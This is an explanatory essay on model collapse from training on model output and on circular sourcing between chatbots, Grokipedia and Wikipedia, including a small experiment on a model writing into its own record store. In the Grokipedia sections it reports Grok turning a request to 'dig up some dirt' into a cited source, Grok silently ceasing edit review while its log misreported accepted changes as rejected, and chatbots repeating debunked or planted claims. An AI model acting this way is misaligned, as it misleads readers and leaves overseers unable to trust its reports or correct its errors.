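Repeated random numbers don't explain all model collapse. With separate random seeds, five of the eight models tested still drifted slowly, and the perplexity of their text rose by about 33% to 100% over three generations. The other three became incoherent. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, filled 93% of its texts with long runs of symbols. Its texts still scored almost perfectly for variety because each was different nonsense, so a study that measured only variety would have missed the collapse.

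Liu and Han looked for the same problem in a peer-reviewed study that used Gemma-2-27B. In the data from one of the study's rounds, three quarters of the texts appeared between 54 and 60 times each, close to the 64 copies that a shared seed would produce in that round. Liu and Han do not claim to know how much this affected the study's conclusions.

This criticism probably doesn't apply to the Nature result. Beam search normally picks the most probable continuations without drawing random numbers, so there would have been no random numbers to repeat. The two worked examples aren't affected either, because they assume fresh random draws in every generation.

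It is less clear whether repeated random numbers affected the other 2026 studies. In Liu and Han's tests, the effect appeared when the software sampled at a temperature of 1.0, but not at 0.7, where it favours probable tokens more strongly. Guo and colleagues mostly used 0.8 and Proskurina and colleagues used 0.9, but Liu and Han did not test temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. If the software in those two studies also shared and repeated its random numbers, their models may have deteriorated faster as a result.

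## When training on model output does harm and when it does not

Most experiments on model collapse trained each new model mainly or entirely on the previous model's output instead of the earlier data, which researchers call replacement. A new crawl of the web adds new data to the old, because most of the older pages are still online. Researchers call this accumulation.

### Replacement and accumulation

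In the example of adult heights, suppose the model is given the standard deviation, 10 cm, and has to estimate only the average. With 100 real heights, its typical error is 1 cm (10 ÷ √100).

Under replacement, the second model is trained on only 100 heights drawn around the first model's estimate, and it adds another error. The errors are independent, so their squares add up. After *k* rounds the typical error is √*k* cm, or 10 cm after 100 rounds.

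Under accumulation, the second model still has the 100 real heights. The new error affects only half of the data, so it moves the estimate half as far. In the third round the new heights are a third of the data, and so on. The squared errors now add up to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the typical error stays below about 1.28 cm no matter how many rounds the loop runs. After 100 rounds, only 1% of the data is real, but the estimate is still nearly as good as the first one.

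*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* proves the same for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from *d* inputs. Each round reuses the original inputs, but the answers come from the previous model, plus fresh noise. If *E* is the first model's squared error, the error after *n* rounds is:

replacement: *E* × *n*

accumulation: *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

Here *E* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise and *T* is the number of examples added per round. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the limit beyond linear regression.

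Accumulation also gives later models more data, but that doesn't explain its whole advantage. The table shows what happens to the height estimate if the amount of data grows just as fast but all of it comes from the latest model.

| Data in round *k* | Typical error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heights from the latest model | 3.2 cm | 10.0 cm | None |
| 100 × *k* heights from the latest model | 1.7 cm | 2.3 cm | None |
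| All earlier heights plus 100 from the latest model | 1.2 cm | 1.3 cm | 1.3 cm |

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove that training purely on model output keeps the error bounded only if the sample grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. Doubling the sample every round would keep the squared error to at most twice the first model's, but a loop that started with 100 heights would need over 100 billion heights by the 30th doubling.

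Xu and colleagues also calculate how often retraining on synthetic data improves a model by luck. In the height example, the second model under replacement is closer to the truth than the first about 35% of the time. A small improvement in an experiment that runs the loop once is therefore weak evidence that retraining on synthetic data helps.

### The experiments with stories and faces

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also tested both regimes on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The training text was TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of very simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated a new set of the same size, and the next model trained from scratch on either the new set alone or all the sets so far.

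Under replacement, the error on held-out stories rose for every model size. By the eighth round, the largest model was producing words such as "possibilitant". Under accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. When the team replaced the data but used as much of it as under accumulation, the models still got worse, though more slowly, as the second row of the table suggests.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was machine-written. The stories have a small vocabulary and contain almost no facts about the world. The experiment is good evidence that keeping the first dataset stabilizes repeated training on model output, but it can't show whether a model would retain rare facts, such as a minor politician's birthday.

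A test on photographs of faces casts some doubt on this. The image models' error grew much more slowly under accumulation than under replacement, but it kept growing. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details like glasses.

### Collapse with the original data still there

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study accumulation for maximum likelihood, the fitting method used in the bell-curve example and, roughly, in training language models. They prove that under certain conditions every model in the loop stays close to the truth, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. The amount of data per round must grow with the number of rounds, but only about as fast as a power of that number's logarithm.

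They then construct cases where accumulation fails. In one, the first model fits the real data very well, but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong. In another, a single family of models eventually collapses whatever the sample size, and the example can be built so that more data delays the collapse arbitrarily little. In both cases, the original data stays in the training set throughout, and the same method would find the right answer if all the data were real.

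These families break the conditions of the positive result, so they are not predictions about chatbots. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet those conditions, at least approximately. One condition is that any small change to the model's parameters must noticeably change its output. Large networks often have parameters that can change together without affecting the output, so it is doubtful that they meet this condition. The proof also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the real data exactly, but no language model reproduces human writing exactly.

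### When a small share of bad data is enough

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is much more pessimistic. It reports that model collapse can occur when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic. Its setting is also regression, but with only one round and with synthetic data from a source with a fixed error.

Suppose 1% of the heights in a collection come from a source whose average is 5 cm too high. The overall average is then 0.05 cm too high, no matter how many heights the collection holds. With 10,000 heights, the sampling error is about 0.1 cm and hides this bias. With a million, it is 0.01 cm, and the bad 1% accounts for most of the remaining error.

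Dohmatob and colleagues prove a general version. As the dataset grows, the model's squared error stops falling at roughly

*p*² × mismatch

where *p* is the synthetic share and the mismatch measures how far the synthetic source is from the truth, also squared. At 1% synthetic data the floor is a ten-thousandth of the mismatch, and at 50% it is a quarter. "Collapse" here means that extra data no longer helps, which is a long way from a model that writes nonsense. Whether the floor matters depends on how bad the source is and how much accuracy the user needs.

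The theorem also predicts that giving the bad data less weight won't remove the floor unless the weight shrinks towards zero. The bad data tends to do more harm to larger models, though it may do less once a model is larger than its dataset.

This is consistent with the result on accumulation. In the accumulation loop, the model that writes the synthetic data learned from the real data, so its errors shrink when each round has more examples. In Dohmatob and colleagues' setting, the source stays equally bad however much data there is. Their definition of synthetic data covers anything whose distribution differs from the real one, whoever wrote it. That would include vandalism and honest mistakes, so an open-contribution knowledge base would have had such a floor long before ChatGPT.

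### What one outside data point can do

In May 2026, news reports said that a single human-made data point could prevent model collapse. Their source is *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a preprint that later appeared in Physical Review Letters with Di Sarra as a fourth author. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* gives the publication date as May 14, 2026.

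Jangjoo and colleagues study exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. In each round, the current model generates *M* data points, *m* more come from outside, and the next model fits them all. Older data disappears. If *m* is zero and the method is maximum likelihood, the models they study end up stuck, producing only a few possibilities. With one outside point in every round, they can keep moving instead. Their long-run behaviour follows a simple rule:

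probability of a given model ∝ *e*^(−2*mD*)

*D* measures how far that model is from the outside source. The rule doesn't contain *M*, so the outside point has the same effect whether the model generates a hundred points or a million.

But avoiding collapse in this sense does not make a model accurate. If one real height is added in each round, then under the rule the estimated average will fluctuate around 170 cm with a typical error of about 7 cm, the same as if you had just averaged the heights of two people (10 ÷ √2). Generating more heights per round doesn't help, because it reduces the new noise but dilutes the real height by the same factor.

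For language the result is weaker still, because one document contains almost no information about most subjects. Suppose a collection covers a million subjects equally often, and a model copies the proportions in its training sample. In each round it trains on 1,000 of the previous model's sentences and one real sentence. The real sentences keep bringing in new subjects, so the model never gets permanently stuck on one. Yet in the long run, two sentences picked at random from its training data would be about the same subject roughly a third of the time, compared with one time in a million in the real collection. Using fifty real sentences per round would lower the first figure to about 1%.

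Some of the publicity claimed more than the preprint does. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", while the preprint says the effect depends on the model and the outside source. *Lost in Retraining*, Foffano's news article from ICTP, the physics institute where Marsili works, is more careful and notes that the models differ from realistic neural networks. The preprint also warns that large networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. The King's release mentions a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says that tests on larger models are still to come.

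The two headline results, 1% bad data and one good data point, address different questions. Dohmatob and colleagues study how accurate a model can become in a single round of training as its dataset grows. Jangjoo and colleagues study whether an endless training loop keeps any variety at all. A model could easily keep some variety and still be inaccurate, as the wandering height estimate shows. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) shows, in a simple model of language, that training only on synthetic data always ends in collapse, but that with real data in the mix, the outcome depends on how much synthetic data developers add.

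### Checking the output and choosing what to post

In all of these loops, everything a model writes goes into the next training set. Real contributors discard some chatbot answers, and developers can check generated data before training on it. Barzilai and Shamir cite work by Feng, Ferbach, Amin and their colleagues in which even minimal feedback about the truth substantially reduces the risk of collapse.

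Even a mediocre checker can be useful. Suppose 20 of every 100 generated answers are wrong, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so the share of errors falls from 20% to about 8%. The share falls because the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A second language model that makes the same mistakes as the first might accept 90% of both, which would leave the share of errors at 20%.

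Work in mathematics and programming is easy to check because software can verify a proof or run a program. An encyclopedia article is harder to check because somebody has to read its sources.

People who post chatbot text also filter it, even if they never check facts. They ask for another draft when the first makes no sense, and they tend to share answers they find interesting or agree with. This removes gibberish, which is probably one reason the most extreme outputs in the laboratory loops would rarely reach the web. It removes plausible errors only if the person posting recognizes them.

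Selection can also push the collection toward one topic. In a made-up example, half of a collection is about celebrities and half about villages, and each model writes about them in the proportions it learned. People post 60% of the celebrity texts but only 20% of the village texts. After five rounds, the share of villages falls to 0.4% under replacement. Under accumulation it falls only to 21%, but it keeps falling with further rounds.

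The limit of 1.28 cm doesn't apply here because it depends on random errors partly cancelling out, which a preference that works the same way every time doesn't do. Accumulating data can only slow the preference's effect. Xu and colleagues similarly find that in fully synthetic training, data must grow even faster to avoid collapse when the fitting method is biased. OpenAI's training of GPT-4o on users' ratings is a real example of such selection, although it happened in a single update rather than over many rounds.

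### Several models instead of one

Most laboratory experiments on training with model output use one model trained repeatedly on its own text, whereas the web contains text from many models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models degrades less than a single model.

The researchers began with identical copies of a pretrained model and split a set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies. After each round, they pooled everything the models had written, shuffled it and split it among them again. They ran this loop ten times with each of two models of about 125 million parameters, OPT-125m and GPT-2, and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

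A single model did best at first because it trained on all the data rather than a share of it, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 models started badly and improved over time. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best. With OPT-125m, the single model had the best average only if the loop ended within three rounds. In a run of 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

The pattern was stronger in larger models. With 350 million parameters, the single model collapsed more severely, and the best group size after ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most, which narrowed the differences between groups. It hardly changed which group size was best.

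Part of the benefit may come from training less. Each of the 16 models saw about 50,000 tokens per round, compared with 800,000 for the single model, so it had less bad text to learn from. Hodel and West accept that smaller training sets help once the text has become poor, but their additional tests suggest that no single factor they checked explains the whole result. The models also generated their text with beam search, which makes the wording less varied, but the overall pattern held with random sampling.

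It is hard to say how many different models the web has in this sense. Hodel and West use a measure from ecology that converts unequal shares into an equivalent number of equally common models. If one chatbot writes 70% of the machine-written text online and three others write 10% each, the measure gives about 2.6, not 4. Even 2.6 is too high, because the measure treats the chatbots as completely different, when many learned from the same web crawls and may share mistakes.

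### Deliberate synthetic data at a larger scale

Developers already deliberately include model-written text in their training data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, tested this practice on more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. These models are small compared with commercial ones, but far larger than those in most collapse experiments.

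The team used Mistral-7B, an open model, to produce two main kinds of synthetic text. The first was web pages rewritten either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. The second was new textbook chapters based on keywords or outlines taken from the web. The team then trained models on web text, on each kind of synthetic text, and on mixtures of web and synthetic text, and measured how well each model predicted a varied set of human-written English.

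| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | About the same; predicted to be worse for larger models |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Same error 5 to 10 times sooner, with enough data |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

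The rewritten pages probably did better because each one started from text a person had written, which kept adding human information to the training set. The textbooks drew mostly on information Mistral had already learned in training. In the mixtures with textbooks, Kang and colleagues see the pattern that collapse theory predicts, but they see no degradation from rewritten pages at the scales they consider foreseeable.

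The study compared synthetic data with unfiltered web text, which makes synthetic data look better than it would against a carefully filtered corpus such as Dolma 3. Rewriting cleans up messy pages, and some of the gain may come from this cleanup alone. The study also measured how well models predict text, which can improve without the models getting more facts right. Rewriting keeps a page's claims, including false ones, as the tests with planted product claims showed.

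The questions that models wrote from Wikipedia and Reddit for Olmo 3 are another example. In both projects, people chose the source text and the instructions, and they measured the result before relying on it. Machine-written text collected in a web crawl has not been prepared or checked in this way.

Both cases also cover only one round. New models were trained on Mistral's text, but those models did not write training text for a third generation. Under replacement, a single round adds only one error to the height estimate, so a good result after one round is weak evidence of what would happen after ten.

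Models trained on recent crawls are closer to the loop that critics worry about. The crawls behind Olmo 3 run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so they must contain some chatbot text. Olmo 3 is usable, so that text did not ruin it. To learn whether the text did any harm, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once on a crawl from before ChatGPT and once on a later crawl of the same size with the same filters. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the later crawl would also contain newer facts.

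### Which assumptions an open collection meets

An open collection as a whole is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. Most of Wikipedia's text predates chatbots, and old web crawls remain available. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore argue that we can learn little about commercial training from studies that delete all earlier data. They also point to the growth in training data, which rose from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama models to 15 trillion for Llama 3. However, they take the loss of rare material seriously.

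Text accumulates less completely on a single page. When an editor replaces a paragraph with a chatbot's version, the next snapshot contains only the chatbot's version. Removing near-copies from a crawl can have the same effect if the rule keeps the latest version, as it does for Olmo 3. A developer who wants the older paragraph has to use an older snapshot.

The calculations for accumulation all assume that the first batch of data is real, but a new subject or a small language may have little human text to accumulate. If a chatbot wrote the first article about a village, that article is the starting point, and keeping it doesn't make it more accurate. Greenlandic Wikipedia was in roughly this position.

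Human contributors still supply far more than one outside document per round, but the total matters less than which topics the documents cover. A thousand new articles about football give a model no information about a rare disease. Similarly, the decline of Stack Overflow means fewer new human answers about new programming tools, where models need them most.

The least realistic assumption is that errors are random. Text from an old chatbot stays online with its mistakes unchanged, so it behaves more like Dohmatob and colleagues' fixed source than like a model that improves as data grows. Pew estimated that about 10% of pages were machine-written. If that were also the share in a training set, the formula would put the floor at 1% of the mismatch. This is a rough guide at best, because the formula comes from linear regression and developers filter and reweight their data. The floor is also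 an average over everything the model learns, and the mismatch could be far larger for a subject on which several chatbots repeat the same false claim.

The number of rounds is still small because developers train a new large model every few months at most. Most of the training text also still comes from before the loop began. Random errors would need many more rounds to do much damage to the average, even if each round's output replaced the earlier training text. But a false claim about an obscure subject can do damage in one round if there is no correct text to counter it.

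## False claims that pass between AI systems and their sources

A false claim can also gain support without anyone training a model on it. In circular sourcing, a claim enters a knowledge base, someone repeats it elsewhere, and someone else then cites the repetition as evidence for the claim.

Unlike model collapse, circular sourcing can happen without any change to a model's weights, and it occurred among human writers long before chatbots. It also damages particular claims rather than the text as a whole. An encyclopedia could be well written and 97% accurate, yet contain thousands of false claims whose cited sources had copied them from the encyclopedia. This adds a faster kind of feedback to premise 5, because a claim can pass back and forth between AI systems and their sources before a developer trains the next model.

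### The Brazilian aardvark

The New Yorker described a well-known case in 2014:

1. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a student from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. He added that people also call it the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a joke.
2. Nobody removed the name. Hundreds of websites picked it up, followed by British newspapers and a book from a university press.
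3. The Wikipedia article later cited one of those newspapers, the Telegraph, which had used the name in 2010.

This citation would pass an ordinary check, because the Telegraph article contains the name. The problem is visible only in the dates, which anyone can compare because Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article. The claim is two years older than its source. In 2011 the cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in his web comic xkcd.

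The coati's nickname became partly true as it spread, because a name is real once enough people use it, but a wrong date of birth stays wrong however often it is repeated.

### How chatbots shorten the circle

The joke needed a journalist who didn't check it and an editor who trusted the journalist. When chatbots pass on a false claim, fewer people have the chance to notice the error. Suppose a model drafts an article about a village and gets the date of its church wrong. Another chatbot finds the article through search and repeats the date to a travel blogger, who publishes it. The next draft of the article can cite the blog. A chatbot can repeat a claim less than a day after it appears on a web page, as the planted page about hot dogs showed.

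Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with its model, Grok, has cited conversations with Grok as sources. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found 1,050 citations in the encyclopedia to conversations that users had held with Grok and shared publicly on X. One was in the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. A user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's long answer included a claim about the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal, and ended by calling some of the dirt solid and some speculative. The claim then appeared near the start of the Grokipedia article, with the conversation as its source.

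Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis". They don't say that the claim about Verhofstadt is false. Such citations are also rare. Their other figures imply that Grokipedia had over 40 million citations, of which about one in 40,000 linked to a shared conversation. But the case shows that a user can create a source for Grokipedia just by asking its own model a leading question.

### Why repetition adds no evidence

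Suppose a village church dates from either 1720 or 1750, and both are equally likely at first. Three websites, each right 80% of the time on such questions, all give 1720. If they worked independently, each one multiplies the odds in favor of 1720 by 4 (80 to 20). The odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about a 98% chance that 1720 is right.

If the other two sites copied the first, they add no evidence. The odds stay at 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, and a hundred more copies wouldn't change that. The jury theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the sources are independent.

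Occasional checking hardly helps. Suppose the two later sites copy the first 90% of the time and check for themselves the other 10%. Each then agrees with the first site 98% of the time when the first is right and 92% of the time when it is wrong. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the first site is right by only 0.98 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.07. If both agree, the chance that 1720 is right rises from 80% to 82%.

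A reader who doesn't know about the copying will believe the 98%. So might a chatbot that finds the same date on three pages.

### What Grokipedia took from Wikipedia

Grokipedia shows what happens when a model takes over the work of volunteers. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them, so Grokipedia is not an open-contribution knowledge base and can't be used to test what happens when anyone can edit.

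Much of that work went directly into Grokipedia, which launched on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis copied nearly all of them within days. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia's commercial arm. About 56% of the articles carried a notice saying that their content was adapted from Wikipedia. These articles averaged 0.90 on a measure of how close they were in meaning to their Wikipedia counterparts, where 1 is the maximum, and the rest averaged 0.77.

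Some articles without the notice also contained copied text. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both say that an Indian power station was "Commissioned on 1996", with the same grammatical mistake, so their agreement on the year is no stronger evidence than a single source. Readers can't detect the copying from the references, because Grokipedia cited Wikipedia and its sister projects only 445 times, about once in every 100,000 citations.

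Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, estimated that, other things being equal, a rarely viewed Wikipedia page had a 0.5% chance of having a Grokipedia version at launch, while one of the most viewed had an 83% chance. Among the pages included, Grokipedia's model was most likely to rewrite those with many references. It was also more likely to rewrite pages with recent edits and reversals by Wikipedia editors, and less likely to rewrite widely read pages.

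Hadad and colleagues treated the Wikipedia notice as a sign that a page was unchanged. This is only roughly right, because Grok had edited some pages that carried the notice, but Triedman and Mantzarlis saw a similar pattern. Articles that Wikipedia rates as its best had usually lost the notice and changed more, as had articles on biography, politics and history. The notice was missing from 93% of articles on controversial topics. Grok thus mostly replaced the text that volunteers had worked on hardest, and kept more of the short, thinly sourced articles, along with any errors in them.

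### How the sources changed

The rewriting also changed which sources the articles cite. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the citations at launch against a list of 880 websites whose reliability Wikipedia editors have discussed. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) looked at the types of sources cited in 1,000 pairs of articles collected in September 2026.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
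|---|---|---|
| **Triedman and Mantzarlis, October 2025** | | |
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| **Mehdizadeh and colleagues, September 2026** | | |
| Citations to news reporting | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Citations to academic work | About 27% | About 10% |
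| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |

Wikipedia has an advantage in the launch comparison, because its own editors made the list and discourage each other from citing the sites they distrust. But Wikipedia also did better under outside ratings. Sites with very low scores made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's.

Studies differ on whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia has more academic sources and more citations overall. At launch, Grokipedia had more academic sites than Wikipedia among its 100 most-cited websites, and about twice as many citations overall. Mehdizadeh and colleagues later found that Grokipedia had fewer academic sources and fewer citations than Wikipedia. Grokipedia may have changed between the studies, but their methods also differed. The later study classified each cited work rather than the website hosting it, so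 a scholarly book scanned on Google Books counted as academic. It also included some of Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles, which tend to have long reference lists.

The studies agree that Grokipedia relies more than Wikipedia on posts by ordinary users. In the 2026 sample, the share of its citations that went to such posts was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. A language model sorted the citations and was much less reliable on the ambiguous ones, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. People are likely to paste chatbot answers into such posts, so citing more of them makes circular sourcing easier.

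### Errors without volunteers to fix them

The type of source doesn't show whether a claim is true. *LLMPEDIA* checked claims against evidence and found that 79.1% of those in Grokipedia were supported and 1.8% were contradicted. Articles a model had written from memory did better, with 86.0% of claims supported and 0.8% contradicted. Web access may have introduced its own mistakes, such as confusing people who share a name; one Grokipedia article combined three people into one.

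Grokipedia merged the career of Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with that of a baseball player who died in 2002. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports that a separate 5,600-word article about him had 32 errors, only seven of which looked like pure invention. He found no errors in his 700-word Wikipedia biography. This is a single case, but few people are better placed to check it. Adair also thought that Grokipedia included useful details that Wikipedia lacked.

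A single author can also slant many articles consistently. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used software to estimate whether the author of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals. The Grokipedia biography seemed to have a more conservative author than the Wikipedia one for nine in ten Republican politicians, but for only about half of Democrats. The apparent slant rose about twice as steeply with a politician's own conservatism on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, so the most liberal politicians' biographies were further left than on Wikipedia and the most conservative politicians' were further right.

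The software can't fully separate taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views, so some of the difference may come from longer descriptions. Koch and Posztos also found no extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. The average shift across all 98,013 biographies they matched was close to zero, so that average alone would have missed the problem.

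Grokipedia's dependence on one company became clear in 2026. Its model had once accepted or rejected most suggested edits within minutes, but DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no decisions after late April. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text. Readers had reported that the SpaceX article omitted the company's June 12 stock market launch, but their suggestions were still pending in August. Adair says updates resumed in late September.

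During those five months, Wikipedia editors could fix a mistake that Grokipedia had copied, but the copy stayed the same. A chatbot looking for a second source might then find the old mistake in Grokipedia and treat it as independent support.

Tracing such a claim is also harder on Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson describe a mass rewrite in March, after which the public log showed many accepted suggestions as rejected. The log for the article on the actress Prunella Scales listed nine accepted changes as rejected, although their content appeared to be in the article. The date check that exposes the aardvark joke would be unreliable with a log like that.

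### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Other companies' chatbots began citing Grokipedia within months of its launch. The marketing firm Ahrefs found it cited in more than 263,000 of ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9%, according to The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. English Wikipedia appeared in about 21%. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports much lower counts for other products, including about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini and two from Perplexity.

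Another firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia made up 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. The firms counted different things and probably used different prompts, so it is unclear how often ordinary users see Grokipedia cited. By March 2026, Ahrefs had counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia.

The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* reports that in tests by the Guardian, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in response to more than a dozen questions. In one answer, it repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness in a trial involving the Holocaust denier David Irving. As one would expect from data voids, it cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, such as the Iranian government's links to a phone company, but not when asked to repeat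 well-known falsehoods, such as those about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

Grokipedia can also repeat claims that have already been debunked. Its original entry on Renée DiResta claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta says that this never happened and that the claim had already publicly embarrassed a journalist who spread it.

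These reports cover separate parts of the loop. Grokipedia uses Grok's answers as sources, and ChatGPT uses Grokipedia as a source. None of the reports traces a single false claim through the whole loop.

### A store that its own reader writes

A laboratory experiment did feed a model's answers back into its sources, on a very small scale. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, a preprint from September 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues gave a model a store of ten short records about an invented company. Nine of them contained a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the software drew eight records at random, the model answered a question from them, and the software added the answer to the store without deleting anything.

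In 220 runs with five models, the stores ended with mostly false records 173 times and mostly true ones 39 times. Only eight runs (3.6%) ended between these two groups, compared with about 21% if the results had been evenly spread, so an average error rate would have described almost none of the runs.

The runs split because the model copies the records it is shown. The more of these are false, the more likely it is to give a false answer, which adds another false record. When the team replaced the model with a coin flip that ignored the records, up to 113 of 300 runs ended in a middle range that the model's runs mostly avoided. Chance matters most in the first few steps, when the store is small and each new record shifts the balance more.

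Larger models were also affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store. Prior knowledge helped somewhat. In tests with 36 real facts, even when every record the models saw was false, they repeated a falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

The team also tried accepting new records only if they agreed with the majority of answers. This made things worse, and every model's store ended about 99% false. The rule counted copies as independent votes, so it kept out the corrections.

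The experiment is closer to an AI agent that keeps private notes than to a shared knowledge base. It had one writer with no outside sources to consult, and nobody could remove a record. Wikipedia has many contributors, who can consult outside sources and remove text, and Grokipedia's model also reads outside pages and rewrites old text. Chen and colleagues note that when new records can replace old ones, theory predicts a steady share of errors instead of two extremes, much like the balance between new errors and corrections on Wikipedia.

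Even for such an agent, the results depend on how it searches its notes. Ranking records by relevance instead of drawing them at random reduced the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points when one in ten records was false at the start, but increased it by about 7 points when nine in ten were. Chen and colleagues make no claim about how often this happens in real products, and they list 37 of the preprint's 87 graded claims as failed, withdrawn or otherwise limited.

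## What vetting and filtering can restore

That experiment had no way to remove false records from the store. In real collections, people and software remove false claims, and others can be stopped when a developer builds a dataset or an AI system composes an answer. Three independent checks that each stop half of all false claims would together let through only one in eight. But checks often share a weakness. For example, a plausible falsehood with a real citation can get past a patroller, a quality filter and a language model.

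### Before an edit goes live

The easiest check is to ask the person editing for a source. Wikimedia's Reference Check does this when someone adds new text without one. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* reports that people who saw the prompt were 2.2 times more likely to publish new content that included a reference and was not reverted within 48 hours. The revert rate for new content fell by 8.6%. The prompt helps with missing citations, but not with cited sources that don't support the text, because chatbots readily supply references.

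Paste Check looks for traces that some chatbots leave in copied text, and asks people who paste such text whether they wrote it. It became a default feature of the English Wikipedia on September 24, 2026. The test plan on Wikimedia Phabricator measures how many of the affected edits are published and not reverted. Anyone can ignore the question or retype the text, so the feature will mostly deter people who didn't know the rules.

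A stronger check is to hold an edit until someone approves it, as several Wikipedia language editions do for newcomers and people without accounts. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022), Tran, Champion and colleagues studied 17 editions and found that this was very effective at keeping poor contributions out of public view. It may have discouraged some people without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most.

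Approval works best against obvious damage, because a reviewer looking for vandalism may not open the cited source. It protects an AI system only if the system reads the approved version, and the English Wikipedia's interface for search engines also returned unapproved edits.

### English Wikipedia's rules on machine-written text

On March 20, 2026, after months of debate, volunteers on the English Wikipedia accepted a ban on using language models to write articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* reports a vote of 40 to 2, while another count is 44 to 2. The German edition had adopted its own ban in February with almost two thirds in favor, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

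The English edition's previous rule, which Willison (2025) quotes, dated from November 2025 and covered only new articles written from scratch. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now also prohibits using a model to add to or rewrite existing articles. It has two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing. They must review the suggestions, and the model must not add content of its own.
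- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language edition. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, they must keep the raw translation out of the live encyclopedia and immediately tag it for review by someone skilled in both languages.

The limits of the first exception are not entirely clear. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes a version that allows "refinements", while *Wikipedia bans use of AI generated content* (Search Engine Journal) quotes one that allows only "basic copyedits". Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes the result as a near-blanket ban.

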